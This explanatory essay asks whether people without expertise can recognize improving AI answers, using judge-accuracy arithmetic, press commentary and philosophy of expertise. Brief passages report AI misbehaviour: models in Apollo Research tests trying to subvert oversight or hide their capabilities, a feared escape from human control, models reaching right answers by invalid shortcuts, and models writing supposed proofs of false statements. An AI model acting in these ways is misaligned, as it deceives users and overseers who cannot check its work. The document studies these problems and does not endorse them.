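# Needing expertise to recognize expert-level AI answers

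## The question, and what it means to recognize a correct answer

A person usually needs some knowledge of a subject to judge whether an AI system has answered a question about it correctly. Almost everyone knows enough to check an everyday answer, but few people can check a research-level derivation in mathematics or the answer to a graduate chemistry problem. Someone without training in the field may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one that reads just as well. If so, people cannot see AI improve beyond their own competence, and the public must judge AI progress by something other than the answers. People dispute whether non-specialists really are this limited, and whether an improvement that most people cannot see should count for much.

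A specialist is a person with research-level training in the field of the question. Everyone else is a non-specialist, however able or educated, so a professor of organic chemistry is a non-specialist when the question is about algebraic geometry.

Many of these gains come from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube", defends the answer line by line, and adds that it fits nicely. A reasoning model considers a pencil and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Anyone who has made coffee can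 see that the second answer is right, but a reader who had never heard of coffee would have little basis for choosing between two orderly explanations.

The sugar-cube answer has fluency, which means that it reads as easy, orderly and confident whether or not it is correct. Mathematicians who grade proofs routinely separate fluency from correctness. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, treats a proof's clarity as independent of its correctness. Its human judges found GPT-5.4's solutions consistently easier to follow than those of other models, and found some open models' solutions too short or too wordy to parse.

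The gains can be large. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest for high-school students, the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just below 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. The contest has only six problems, so the exact scores are imprecise, but noise can't plausibly explain a difference this large. A person who can't follow an olympiad proof could have read solutions from both years without noticing the improvement.

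### Answers and derivations

Some questions have a final answer, such as a number, a formula or a choice among options. If specialists supply a reference answer in advance, non-specialists can mark responses by comparing them with it. This takes no expertise, but they still depend on the specialists who supplied the answer. Open problems and questions from a user's own work often have no reference answer.

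One bad step in a derivation or proof makes the whole argument invalid, and a familiar algebra trick shows how hard that step can be to notice. Let a and b be equal and nonzero. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², which factors into (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling the common factor gives a + b = b, so 2b = b, and 2 = 1. Every step is valid except the cancellation, which divides both sides by zero, since a − b = 0. Readers can tell that something went wrong here because the conclusion is absurd, but a false conclusion in a research paper usually looks no stranger than a true one.

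Under the marking instructions in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical solutions step by step, a step is incorrect if it relies in any way on an earlier incorrect step, even if its own computation is right. If a solver writes that a similar argument covers a second case, the grader has to confirm that it does. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a standard for grading AI systems' proofs of the six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Only a complete argument earns the full 7 points, and a proof that leaves any essential step unproved earns 0.

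Longer derivations are harder to verify. Suppose each step of a fifty-step derivation independently has a 99% chance of being sound. The whole derivation then has only about a 60% chance of being sound (0.99 to the fiftieth power is 0.605). A reader who can follow only forty-five of the steps still cannot vouch for the result. Computers can check proofs in formal languages such as Lean, but most derivations people see are written in ordinary prose.

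A correct final answer does not guarantee a sound derivation, because a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a similar problem occurs, in which a model replaces the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory or extending a pattern from a few cases. Their automatic judge, calibrated against labels from PhD-level specialists, flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Among answers scored as correct on the contest and exam problems, it flagged between 8.2% and 44.1%, depending on the model.

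These figures are rough. The judge agreed with the specialists about three times in four and missed 39% of the shortcuts they had confirmed, so the true rates on hard problems are probably higher. Some shortcuts also still establish the answer. In one example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number, and it estimates their size and tests candidates nearby. This method may bypass the number theory the problem was meant to test, but the answer is certainly right, because a number has only one factorization into primes and anyone with suitable software can multiply the six together. Some hard answers are easy to check once found, but most derivations are not. Ren and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may have escaped attention partly because, on contest problems and above, checking a derivation often takes more domain expertise than many computer scientists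 have.

A reader who cannot check the steps of a proof cannot always rely on the model to say when it has failed. MathArena tests this by taking true statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, altering them to make them false, and asking models to prove them. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or declines to prove it, and fails if it gives a supposed proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16%, and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%.

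### What there is to recognize

Seeing that a particular answer is correct is only part of recognizing progress. Whether one system is better than another depends on how often each is right, and a single answer is weak evidence of that, because a model that solves 40% of a set of problems still produces many correct solutions. To notice that systems are improving, someone also has to compare this year's systems with last year's on problems where their results would differ.

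A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. A topologist may recognize a correct proof at once and have no idea whether an older model could have written it. Someone who cannot follow the proof at all can read that olympiad scores rose from 5% to 98% and rightly conclude that systems have improved, but they are relying on the graders. The argument about expertise concerns what people can learn directly from the answers.

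Exposure here means whether a person ever gives an AI system tasks hard enough to show a gain. Even a topologist who asks only for recipes and polite emails won't see that a new model is better at topology. Low exposure and an inability to judge answers lead to the same complaint, that the new model seems much like the old one, so it helps to distinguish them.

### How much of a gain a judge can see

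A judge's hit rate, h, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts as correct. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. Discernment is the difference between the two, h − f. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge who accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, for example by accepting everything.

Other fields use the same quantities under different names. Statisticians call h the sensitivity of a test, 1 − f its specificity, and h − f Youden's J, the name used in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Psychologists who study misinformation use signal detection theory. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains that this theory treats the ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from a general readiness to accept claims of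 either kind.

Replacing the two rates with one number, the percentage of answers that a judge marks correctly, is misleading when correct and incorrect answers are unequal in number. *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability*, on the detection of lies, explains that a person inclined to believe everything scores well on a set that is mostly true. For example, a hypothetical judge with h = 0.75 and f = 0.70 would mark 48% of the answers correctly if 40% of them were correct, and 66% if 80% were correct, with no change in discernment.

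Now let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct. The judge accepts a share h of the correct ones and a share f of the rest, so the total share that the judge accepts is

A = hp + f(1 − p) = f + (h − f)p

If the model improves while h and f stay fixed, the change in acceptance is

ΔA = (h − f)Δp

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula for language models that grade other models' answers. The algebra is the same when the judge is a person.

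This example has three invented judges and a model that improves from answering 40% of questions correctly to 80%. None of the rates below comes from a study of real people.

| Judge | h | f | h − f | Accepts when 40% are correct | Accepts when 80% are correct | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 44% | 78% | about 30 |
| Trusting non-specialist | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 72% | 74% | about 7,700 |
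| Distrustful non-specialist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 27% | 29% | about 7,900 |

The model has doubled its accuracy. The specialist sees acceptance rise by 34 points and each non-specialist sees it rise by 2.

The last column gives the number of answers from each model that a judge would have to mark in order to detect the change reliably. Power, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, is the ability of an experiment to measure an effect through statistical noise. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, with separate questions for the two models, the standard approximation is

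n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂)] / (A₂ − A₁)²

where A₁ and A₂ are the two acceptance rates. The difference enters squared, so halving a judge's discernment roughly quadruples the work. A trusting non-specialist who marked ten hard answers a day would need about two years on the old model and another two on the new one. The specialist could finish both in a week. In principle a large crowd of non-specialists could pool its verdicts and find the two-point rise, provided that somebody collected them and that nothing else had shifted in the meantime.

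When discernment is low, perceived quality barely changes with the model's accuracy and depends mostly on how readily the judge accepts answers in general. The trusting non-specialist accepts 72% of the output of a model that is right 40% of the time, while the distrustful non-specialist accepts 29% of the output of a model that is right 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues derive a crossing point, f/(f + 1 − h) in the notation used here, below which a judge overrates a model's accuracy and above which the judge underrates it. This point is 74% for the trusting non-specialist and 26% for the distrustful one. People who cannot check answers are therefore not necessarily credulous. In judgments of news headlines, a very different task, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found that people erred somewhat more towards doubting true items than towards believing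 false ones.

One can try to correct for a poor judge by solving the acceptance formula for p, which gives p = (A − f)/(h − f). Lee and colleagues credit this adjustment to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It works well when discernment, h − f, is high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that it becomes unstable when discernment is low, because every error in the numerator is divided by a number close to zero. Suppose the trusting non-specialist accepts 74% of answers and has a discernment of 0.05. If f is 0.70, the model is right 80% of the time. If f is really 0.72, the model is right 40% of the time, so a two-point error in estimating f is enough to erase the entire improvement.

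The assumption that h and f stay fixed is the weakest part of this arithmetic. Models change in style as well as accuracy, and more fluent wrong answers may raise f. If the trusting non-specialist's f goes from 0.70 to 0.75 while the model stays at 40% correct, acceptance rises by 3 points, more than it did when accuracy doubled. Errors can also become harder to find. Shao and colleagues report that marking proofs by hand took longer as problems grew harder and errors more subtle. A judge who prefers a confident error to a hedged truth can have an f above h, which makes discernment negative and a better model look worse to them.

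Exposure can be added to the same formula. If only a share e of a person's tasks is hard enough for the old and new models to perform differently, the visible change is e(h − f)Δp. For a specialist with an e of 5%, acceptance rises by 1.7 points across all tasks, slightly less than for a non-specialist who asks only hard questions. The specialist could see the gain within an afternoon or two by asking harder questions, but the non-specialist is already asking them.

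## The view that expert-level gains go unseen by most people

By the end of 2024, many journalists were reporting that AI progress had slowed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested in November that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and many users felt that chatbots had barely improved since GPT-4's release in March 2023. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that broke records on several of the hardest technical tests. Weeks later, many mainstream news sites still had not mentioned it. In the TIME essay *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Garrison Lovely (2025) argued that progress had not stalled but had "just become invisible to most people".

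His evidence came from tests that few people would take. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 outscored specialists on it, and o3 added about ten points more in December. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI systems to fix real bugs in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), a companion post for his newsletter, Lovely added that models had gone from 2% to 25% on perhaps the hardest mathematics benchmark at the time. He also withdrew his June 2024 claim that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4.

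In *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, published in Vox the same month, Kelsey Piper argued that casual observers miss gains in specialized fields. Piper added that models were also nearing the maximum scores on standard benchmarks, so published scores were becoming a worse substitute for first-hand impressions.

The scores Lovely cited are now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. That tier did not exist when Lovely wrote. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had found that models had seen some of the problems in training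 and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Some of the rise that Lovely cited may therefore have come from memorization.

### The argument step by step

Neither writer numbers any premises, but the strongest version of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI's recent gains fall mostly on tasks above most people's competence.
2. Most people do not give AI systems such tasks.
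3. If they did, they could not mark the answers.
4. People judge AI progress by what they see for themselves.
5. So public judgments of AI progress lag behind the progress itself.

Premise 2, about exposure, and premise 3, about discernment, belong to separate arguments. Either one is enough to reach the conclusion if the remaining premises hold.

Premise 4 looks the weakest. Lovely partly blames news coverage, which would matter little if people relied only on their own experience. The evidence he gives for changing his own mind is mostly published scores, not chemistry answers he had checked. People who learn about AI from news and published scores can keep up with progress they cannot see for themselves, but they also pick up their sources' mistakes. Lovely's two pieces originally cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that materials scientists working with AI discovered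 44% more materials. MIT later disowned the paper. Lovely had taken the result on trust, as almost any reader would have, and both pieces now carry a correction.

### Not asking, and not being able to tell

Lovely writes that most people won't notice an improvement in graduate-level science "because they aren't doing graduate-level science work". That explanation doesn't cover the case where somebody gives them the questions and both models' answers.

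The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, makes the stronger claim that people have trouble recognizing intelligence greater than their own. He argues that it is easy to notice when someone is less clever than you, because you can see them lose track of the argument and contradict themselves. Someone cleverer may confuse you, but so may someone talking nonsense. Goedecke wrote this a few months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, having needed that long to decide that the model was good at his own work.

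He imagines judging chess computers without any objective measure of chess ability. He would have been impressed as the programs went from laughable to beating him every time. He is not a strong player, and programs from the early 1980s would already beat him, so progress would have seemed to stop there, even though by his account modern engines have double the rating of those early ones. He concludes that if language models kept getting smarter, people would see rapid improvement until the models matched them, and then "an immediate plateau".

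Goedecke admits that this is an underwhelming explanation. A real plateau would feel the same, so the feeling is not evidence for either side. The chess example also works only because he stipulates that nobody can measure chess ability. In real chess, someone who barely knows the rules can have two engines play each other and count the wins.

If most people miss expert-level gains because they rarely give AI systems hard tasks, anyone who starts doing so should soon notice that newer models are better, even without expertise in the subject. If people miss the gains because they lack the expertise to judge the answers, they should keep rating old and new answers about equally, however many they read. A physicist would then notice the gain in physics but miss an equal gain in algebraic geometry.

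Lack of exposure and lack of discernment also have different remedies. Cheaper access to the best models, some instruction, and encouragement to try harder questions can give more people exposure, but they don't improve discernment. Goedecke's own method, which is open only to people who can do the work themselves, is to give a model a problem he is already working on and compare its solution with his. He says that without engaging with the problem himself, he would have no idea whether the solution was any good.

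The effects of the two obstacles also multiply. For the invented non-specialist in the earlier table, doubling the model's accuracy would raise acceptance by 0.1 points if only 5% of tasks were hard enough to show a gain. Removing either obstacle alone would bring the rise to about 2 points, and removing both would bring it to 34.

### Casual and professional users

Most statements of this view from 2026 are about which AI tools people have used. *The three realities of AI* (Axios, 2026) reported an April post on X in which Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder and former head of AI at Tesla, described "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point and based their opinion of AI on it. Another group pays for the strongest coding agents, which write, run and correct software for long stretches, and uses them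 professionally in programming, mathematics or research. He thought the two groups were talking past each other because each was accurately describing the tools it had used.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes Karpathy contrasting ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbles simple questions in viral videos, with a paid agent that can spend an hour coherently restructuring a whole code base. Willison adds that voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, which many users don't realize because they naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the best one. Whether people see expert-level gains therefore depends on which model they use as well as what they ask.

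In December 2025 Karpathy noticed that his own work had quickly changed from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating about 80% of it to an agent. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an interviewer he doubted whether "a normal person actually realizes that this happened". But programmers have both exposure and discernment, because they set hard tasks and can read and run the code, so their experience can't show which of the two other people lack.

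In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, tells readers to pay for a $20-a-month AI subscription, choose the most capable model instead of the default, and give it real work instead of quick questions. He suggests that a lawyer give it a contract and an accountant give it a client's full tax return. This is sensible advice for seeing progress in one's own field, because a lawyer can tell whether the model has found the dangerous clauses in a contract, but the lawyer would learn much less from giving it a topology problem.

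OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers on the same $20 Plus plan by how much reasoning text the model produces for them, since models usually reason for longer on harder questions. A user at the 95th percentile gets seven times as much reasoning text as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, 14% had never used reasoning.

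These figures are a reasonable proxy for exposure, but they have limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. In poorer countries, Plus subscribers may be unusually keen users, and the comparison leaves out the most advanced plan. It also can't distinguish people who neglect hard questions from people who have none to ask. And it measures how much reasoning went into an answer, not whether the user could tell that the answer was right.

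OpenAI also has an interest in this diagnosis, because if the problem is exposure, the solution is to use its products more. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports that Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, called closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them the biggest AI story of 2026. In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, heise online remarked that such a warning is also advertising. The warning could still be true, but usage data from the seller is weak evidence that ordinary users are missing something they need.

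### When everyday answers stop improving

The view also depends on a third mechanism, a ceiling: it holds that AI systems already answer most everyday questions well enough that a better model has little to add. If everyday answers were still getting much better, people would see the improvement in their recipes and emails, and low exposure would not hide progress.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the models had "already saturated the chat use case", according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6*. He told CNBC that they would not get much better at it and might even get worse, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* reported. In a later interview published by VKTR, he said the main thing consumers wanted was "not more IQ", though businesses still wanted it. He made the first remark just after GPT-5's difficult launch,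 when it suited OpenAI to say that chat had little room left for improvement.

A ceiling on accuracy can by itself make acceptance plateau, even if a person judges answers as well as before and asks the same questions. Suppose 95% of a person's tasks are everyday ones, on which their discernment is a respectable 0.6. If one generation of models raises accuracy on those tasks from 55% to 95%, acceptance across all tasks rises by about 23 points. If the next raises it from 95% to 97%, acceptance rises by about 1 point.

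Goedecke's example is an informal test in which Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Anyone can see that the stronger models produce better drawings. But if one model puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which model is better.

"Saturated" could mean that the answers are correct or only that users are satisfied with them. Lovely wrote in January 2025 that everyday users still frequently encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A user who doesn't notice one is as satisfied as a user who got a correct answer. Satisfaction can therefore level off while accuracy still has room to improve, and in that case the apparent ceiling is partly due to users missing errors in answers to easier questions.

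Karpathy gives a different reason why everyday use has changed less. Training works best where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests, and writing or advice is much harder to score. Companies also earn more from technical work, so they put more effort into it. If he is right, everyday answers could still improve a good deal, and casual users would notice if companies found a way to train for them. If everyday answers had instead reached a true ceiling, casual users would never notice an improvement, and one who said the new model seemed no better would be right about their own tasks.

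### What its holders fear

Lovely worries most that policymakers and the public will ignore AI's progress because they "can't see the improvements first-hand". Visible blunders, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", make it easy to dismiss progress in specialized fields. He reports that many supporters and opponents of regulation believe the US government will not require safeguards until a major incident forces it to. That incident could be a harmless demonstration or a disaster. In his worst case, an AI system permanently escapes human control without warning, or after a warning that nobody heeded.

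He also cites December 2024 tests by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models. When the researchers told capable models to pursue a goal strongly, the models sometimes tried to subvert oversight or hide what they could do. A model that hid its abilities could mislead even a specialist who asked hard questions and could grade every answer.

Others who agree that the public underrates AI have different fears, and may want very different things from a better-informed public. Shumer thinks the gap keeps people from preparing for the loss of office jobs, and he advises them to build up savings and be careful with debt. In its 2026 report, OpenAI warns that countries which use AI less deeply will fall behind economically. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI called the gap between use and capability "immense". It also asked for minimal additional regulation of almost all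 uses of current technology, while treating the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic.

People who see the gains may not respond as any of these writers would like. Besides the power users and the doubters, Axios describes a group of "resisters", who understand AI, believe they know where it is heading, and want no part of it.

Lovely's fear about policymakers also rests on premise 4. It is justified only if officials judge AI by their own use of it, or by the impressions of voters who judge it that way. His essay doesn't show that officials do this, and a legislator who can't check a proof can still ask a mathematician.

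## The view that outsiders can recognize expertise they do not share

A legislator who can't follow a proof may have good reason to believe it is correct after asking a mathematician about it. People rely on doctors and engineers in the same way. On this view, they can rely on AI systems too, because someone who can't judge an answer may still have good evidence about the person or system that produced it.

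The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on another person's knowledge can be rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having any of the evidence himself, and nobody lives long enough to collect the evidence for everything they believe. According to Hardwig, a layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for her claim. The layman's reasons concern the expert, for example that she has done the necessary research, and they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for yourself.

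Specialists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment that no single person could have done. The paper reporting it had 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

The layman must still choose whom to trust. Hardwig thought that good questions would expose only the more obvious quacks. A layman can ask other experts to rank the rest, but he then relies on those experts too. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was somewhat more hopeful. He asked whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other can have good grounds for believing one of them while remaining a novice.

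### Statements that anyone can check later

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can assess it, and exoteric if ordinary people can too. An esoteric statement can later become exoteric. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, most people could only have guessed whether it was true, but on the day anyone in the street in Santa Fe will know. People who see astronomers repeatedly get such predictions right can infer, without learning any astronomy, that astronomers have some special way of knowing.

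Similarly, most people can't say what would fix a broken air conditioner, but they can see that it is running again after a technician has worked on it. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation for success when there are very many possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon chose among indefinitely many sequences of steps.

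Some of what AI systems do becomes exoteric almost at once, meaning that outsiders can check it. If a model repairs a program that kept crashing, the user can see that the program no longer crashes. Outsiders can also see when Goedecke's chess engines win.

A theorem in algebraic geometry may have no consequence that a layperson could observe, and a false theorem could stand for years without anything visibly going wrong. Evidence of expertise that laypeople can observe is therefore plentiful in engineering and medicine but scarce in pure mathematics, where some of the most impressive AI results are.

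### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about people, but each has a counterpart for an AI system.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, but can watch two experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. A user could press a model with objections, or have two models criticize each other's answers. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since practised debaters and coached witnesses give them too. They are a worse sign in a language model, which replies quickly and smoothly to almost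 anything. For example, the model that answered "a sugar cube" also had a defence for every line of the riddle.

Agreement between experts counts only so far as they are independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right. The reason is clear from Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds on a claim. When one judge accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct go up by a factor of h/f, the judge's hit rate divided by the false acceptance rate. When a second judge also accepts it, the odds go up by a further factor of

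P(second accepts | first accepts, answer correct) / P(second accepts | first accepts, answer wrong)

Suppose that two AI models each accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that half of all answers are correct. An answer that one model accepts then has an 80% chance of being correct. If the models' errors are independent, acceptance by the second model raises that chance to 94%. If the second model just repeats the first one's decision, the chance stays at 80%. In an intermediate case, where the second model accepts 95% of the correct answers that the first accepted and 80% of the wrong ones, the chance rises only to 83%.

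Models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, and so may make the same mistakes. A user who gets the same derivation from three chatbots can't easily tell whether they reached it independently. Human specialists may be more independent, although they also disagree with one another. Goldman notes that people in the same field often share influences too.

Third-party appraisal of human experts includes degrees, professional licences and references, while for AI systems it mostly means benchmark scores and outside evaluations. A degree is informative because a student who can pass the exams can usually do related work too. That inference is weaker for a model that may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI found that this had happened with SWE-bench Verified. Hardwig's point also applies to benchmarks, since a reader who trusts a score is trusting whoever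 wrote and marked the test.

Outsiders can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than they can judge the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, which could produce this difference without anyone lying.

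Even if a mathematician paid by a model's developer is sincere in praising the model, the developer chose whom to pay and may also choose which opinions to publish. Critics can have interests too, for instance if they work for a rival company or fear for their jobs. Hardwig observes that an expert's bias matters much more to a layman than to the expert's peers, because the peers can test the argument themselves. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is even harder for a novice to detect, for example when researchers competing for funds overstate their results to outsiders.

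Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. An AI system's track record could include programs that ran, forecasts that came true, and treatments that worked. But developers keep replacing their models. Goldman says a novice can infer that people trained by proven experts are probably competent too, but it is less clear that a new model keeps all the abilities of the old one.

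Another difficulty is that the public may hear only about the successes. A system that solves 1% of the open problems it attempts will solve about ten out of a thousand. That would be a remarkable achievement, but someone who didn't know about the 990 failures would badly overestimate the chance that the system's next answer was right.

Using any of this evidence also takes some knowledge of the field. A novice has to know which institutions have earned their reputations, and whether success at programming is evidence of skill in chemistry. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed" and concedes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up the track records of rival witnesses.

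### Checking an answer and producing one

People who think outsiders can recognize expertise often add that checking an answer is easier than producing it. If so, a person can judge answers well beyond what they could produce themselves.

Factorization is a clear case. The number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Someone looking for a factor by trying the primes in order would have to test more than ten million before finding one. Checking the answer takes one long multiplication, which a schoolchild could do on paper. On questions like this, a non-specialist can have a discernment of nearly 1, because the check separates correct answers from wrong ones. The multiplication settles whether the two numbers are factors, though not whether they are prime.

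Finding the gap in a long proof is different, because no single calculation can show whether the proof is sound. The reader has to confirm every step and also notice what the author left out. If a proof covers four cases and there is a fifth, every line may be true, and only someone who understands the subject well enough to think of the fifth case will notice the gap. This can take about as much knowledge as writing the proof, and occasionally more, since the author missed the fifth case.

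Reviewers miss many errors in ordinary research papers. Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise* quotes an editor who inserted eight errors into a paper before sending it to reviewers. A few commented on four or five, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none. This is a second-hand report about reviewers who had no training in the task, so it is weak evidence of how often a mathematician would miss a gap. But it does count against assuming that checking work is easy whenever producing it is hard.

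### When the outcome doesn't settle the matter

Economists have studied goods that buyers find hard to judge even after buying and using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for these. By contrast, buyers can judge a sofa in the shop and a restaurant meal once they have eaten it.

Car repair is one of Goldman's examples of expertise that a novice can verify. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a car that needs only a small adjustment will also run if the mechanic replaces the whole engine. In Chiu and Karni's *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), the customer can judge whether the repair was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. Goldman's novice is therefore right to infer that the mechanic can fix cars, but still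 doesn't know whether the mechanic chose the right repair.

Ignorance does seem to hurt buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may also differ from other people in health and habits, so ignorance may not explain the whole gap.

Expert advice from AI fits this description fairly well. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats language models as suppliers in credence goods markets, alongside human advisers on medicine, money and law. A program written by a model may run perfectly but contain a security hole that its user would never find. The reader of a research-level derivation is worse off than the car owner, because there may be no simple test like starting the engine. Even when the result matches a known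 answer, the model may have reached it by the kind of shortcut that Ren and colleagues found.

The seller's incentives depend on how the buyer pays. A mechanic who charges by the job may sell unnecessary repairs. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee gains little from making an answer more elaborate than it needs to be, but it could save money by giving a hard question to a cheaper model. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this undertreatment when a repair shop does the equivalent, and a subscriber who can't judge the answer may not notice it.

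Several customs protect buyers who can't judge quality. Customers can refuse to pay if the car doesn't run, or ask to see the part the mechanic replaced. Some countries separate doctors from pharmacies, so that whoever prescribes a drug doesn't profit from selling it. The nearest equivalent for AI is an evaluator who doesn't sell the model and whose income doesn't depend on the result. Buyers still have to trust the evaluator, but the evaluator has less reason to mislead them.

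### How specialists know what to ignore

The sociologist Harry Collins has long studied how scientists dismiss fringe claims. In his account, they learn which papers to read and which to ignore through years of face-to-face contact with colleagues, and they reject most fringe papers without much agonizing instead of refuting each one. An outsider with the same papers but no such contact can easily mistake a fringe paper for a serious one, because many fringe authors are qualified scientists who write in the standard style.

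In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI. They made two customized versions of ChatGPT, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online repository for alternative views, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work or reveal their source. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the model did not need retraining.

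The customized model's answers were fluent, detailed and mostly wrong. Physicists have no accepted explanation for the value of the fine structure constant, but one answer presented it as a consequence of deeper principles and listed ten derivations. Two physicists scored the customized model's answers on gravitational waves between 0 and 2 out of 10, and ordinary ChatGPT's between 6 and 10. The authors who were not physicists say they could not have told the difference without help.

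The paper calls this a demonstration, and it did not test ordinary readers. It is good evidence that a model can present fringe physics fluently, but much weaker evidence about how many people would believe it. The setup also hid the sources, the evidence Goldman would tell a novice to look for. A reader who put the same question to ordinary ChatGPT would have got a conflicting answer. The conflict wouldn't show which answer was right, but it would be a reason to ask a physicist.

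Collins is harder to classify. He isn't a physicist, but he has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed tests in which an outsider tries to answer questions as a specialist would. He asked several language models to write up the supposed discovery of a black hole spiralling together with a neutron star ten times as massive as the sun. Neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the problem. Someone without research training in a field can therefore learn to set a revealing test, but few people will spend decades learning how.

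### Seeing capability through testimony

Supporters of this view concede that outsiders mostly rely on testimony to judge capability. Someone has to tell them that the prediction came before the eclipse, that the benchmark questions were hard, or that a qualified mathematician has read the proof. But supporters reject the premise that people judge AI progress only by what they see for themselves.

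Good testimony can make up for a complete lack of discernment. The trusting non-specialist in the earlier table barely notices when a model's accuracy doubles. If reliable examiners report the accuracy before and after, that person learns of the full improvement without reading any answers. Testimony can also make up for low exposure, because it reaches people who never ask a hard question.

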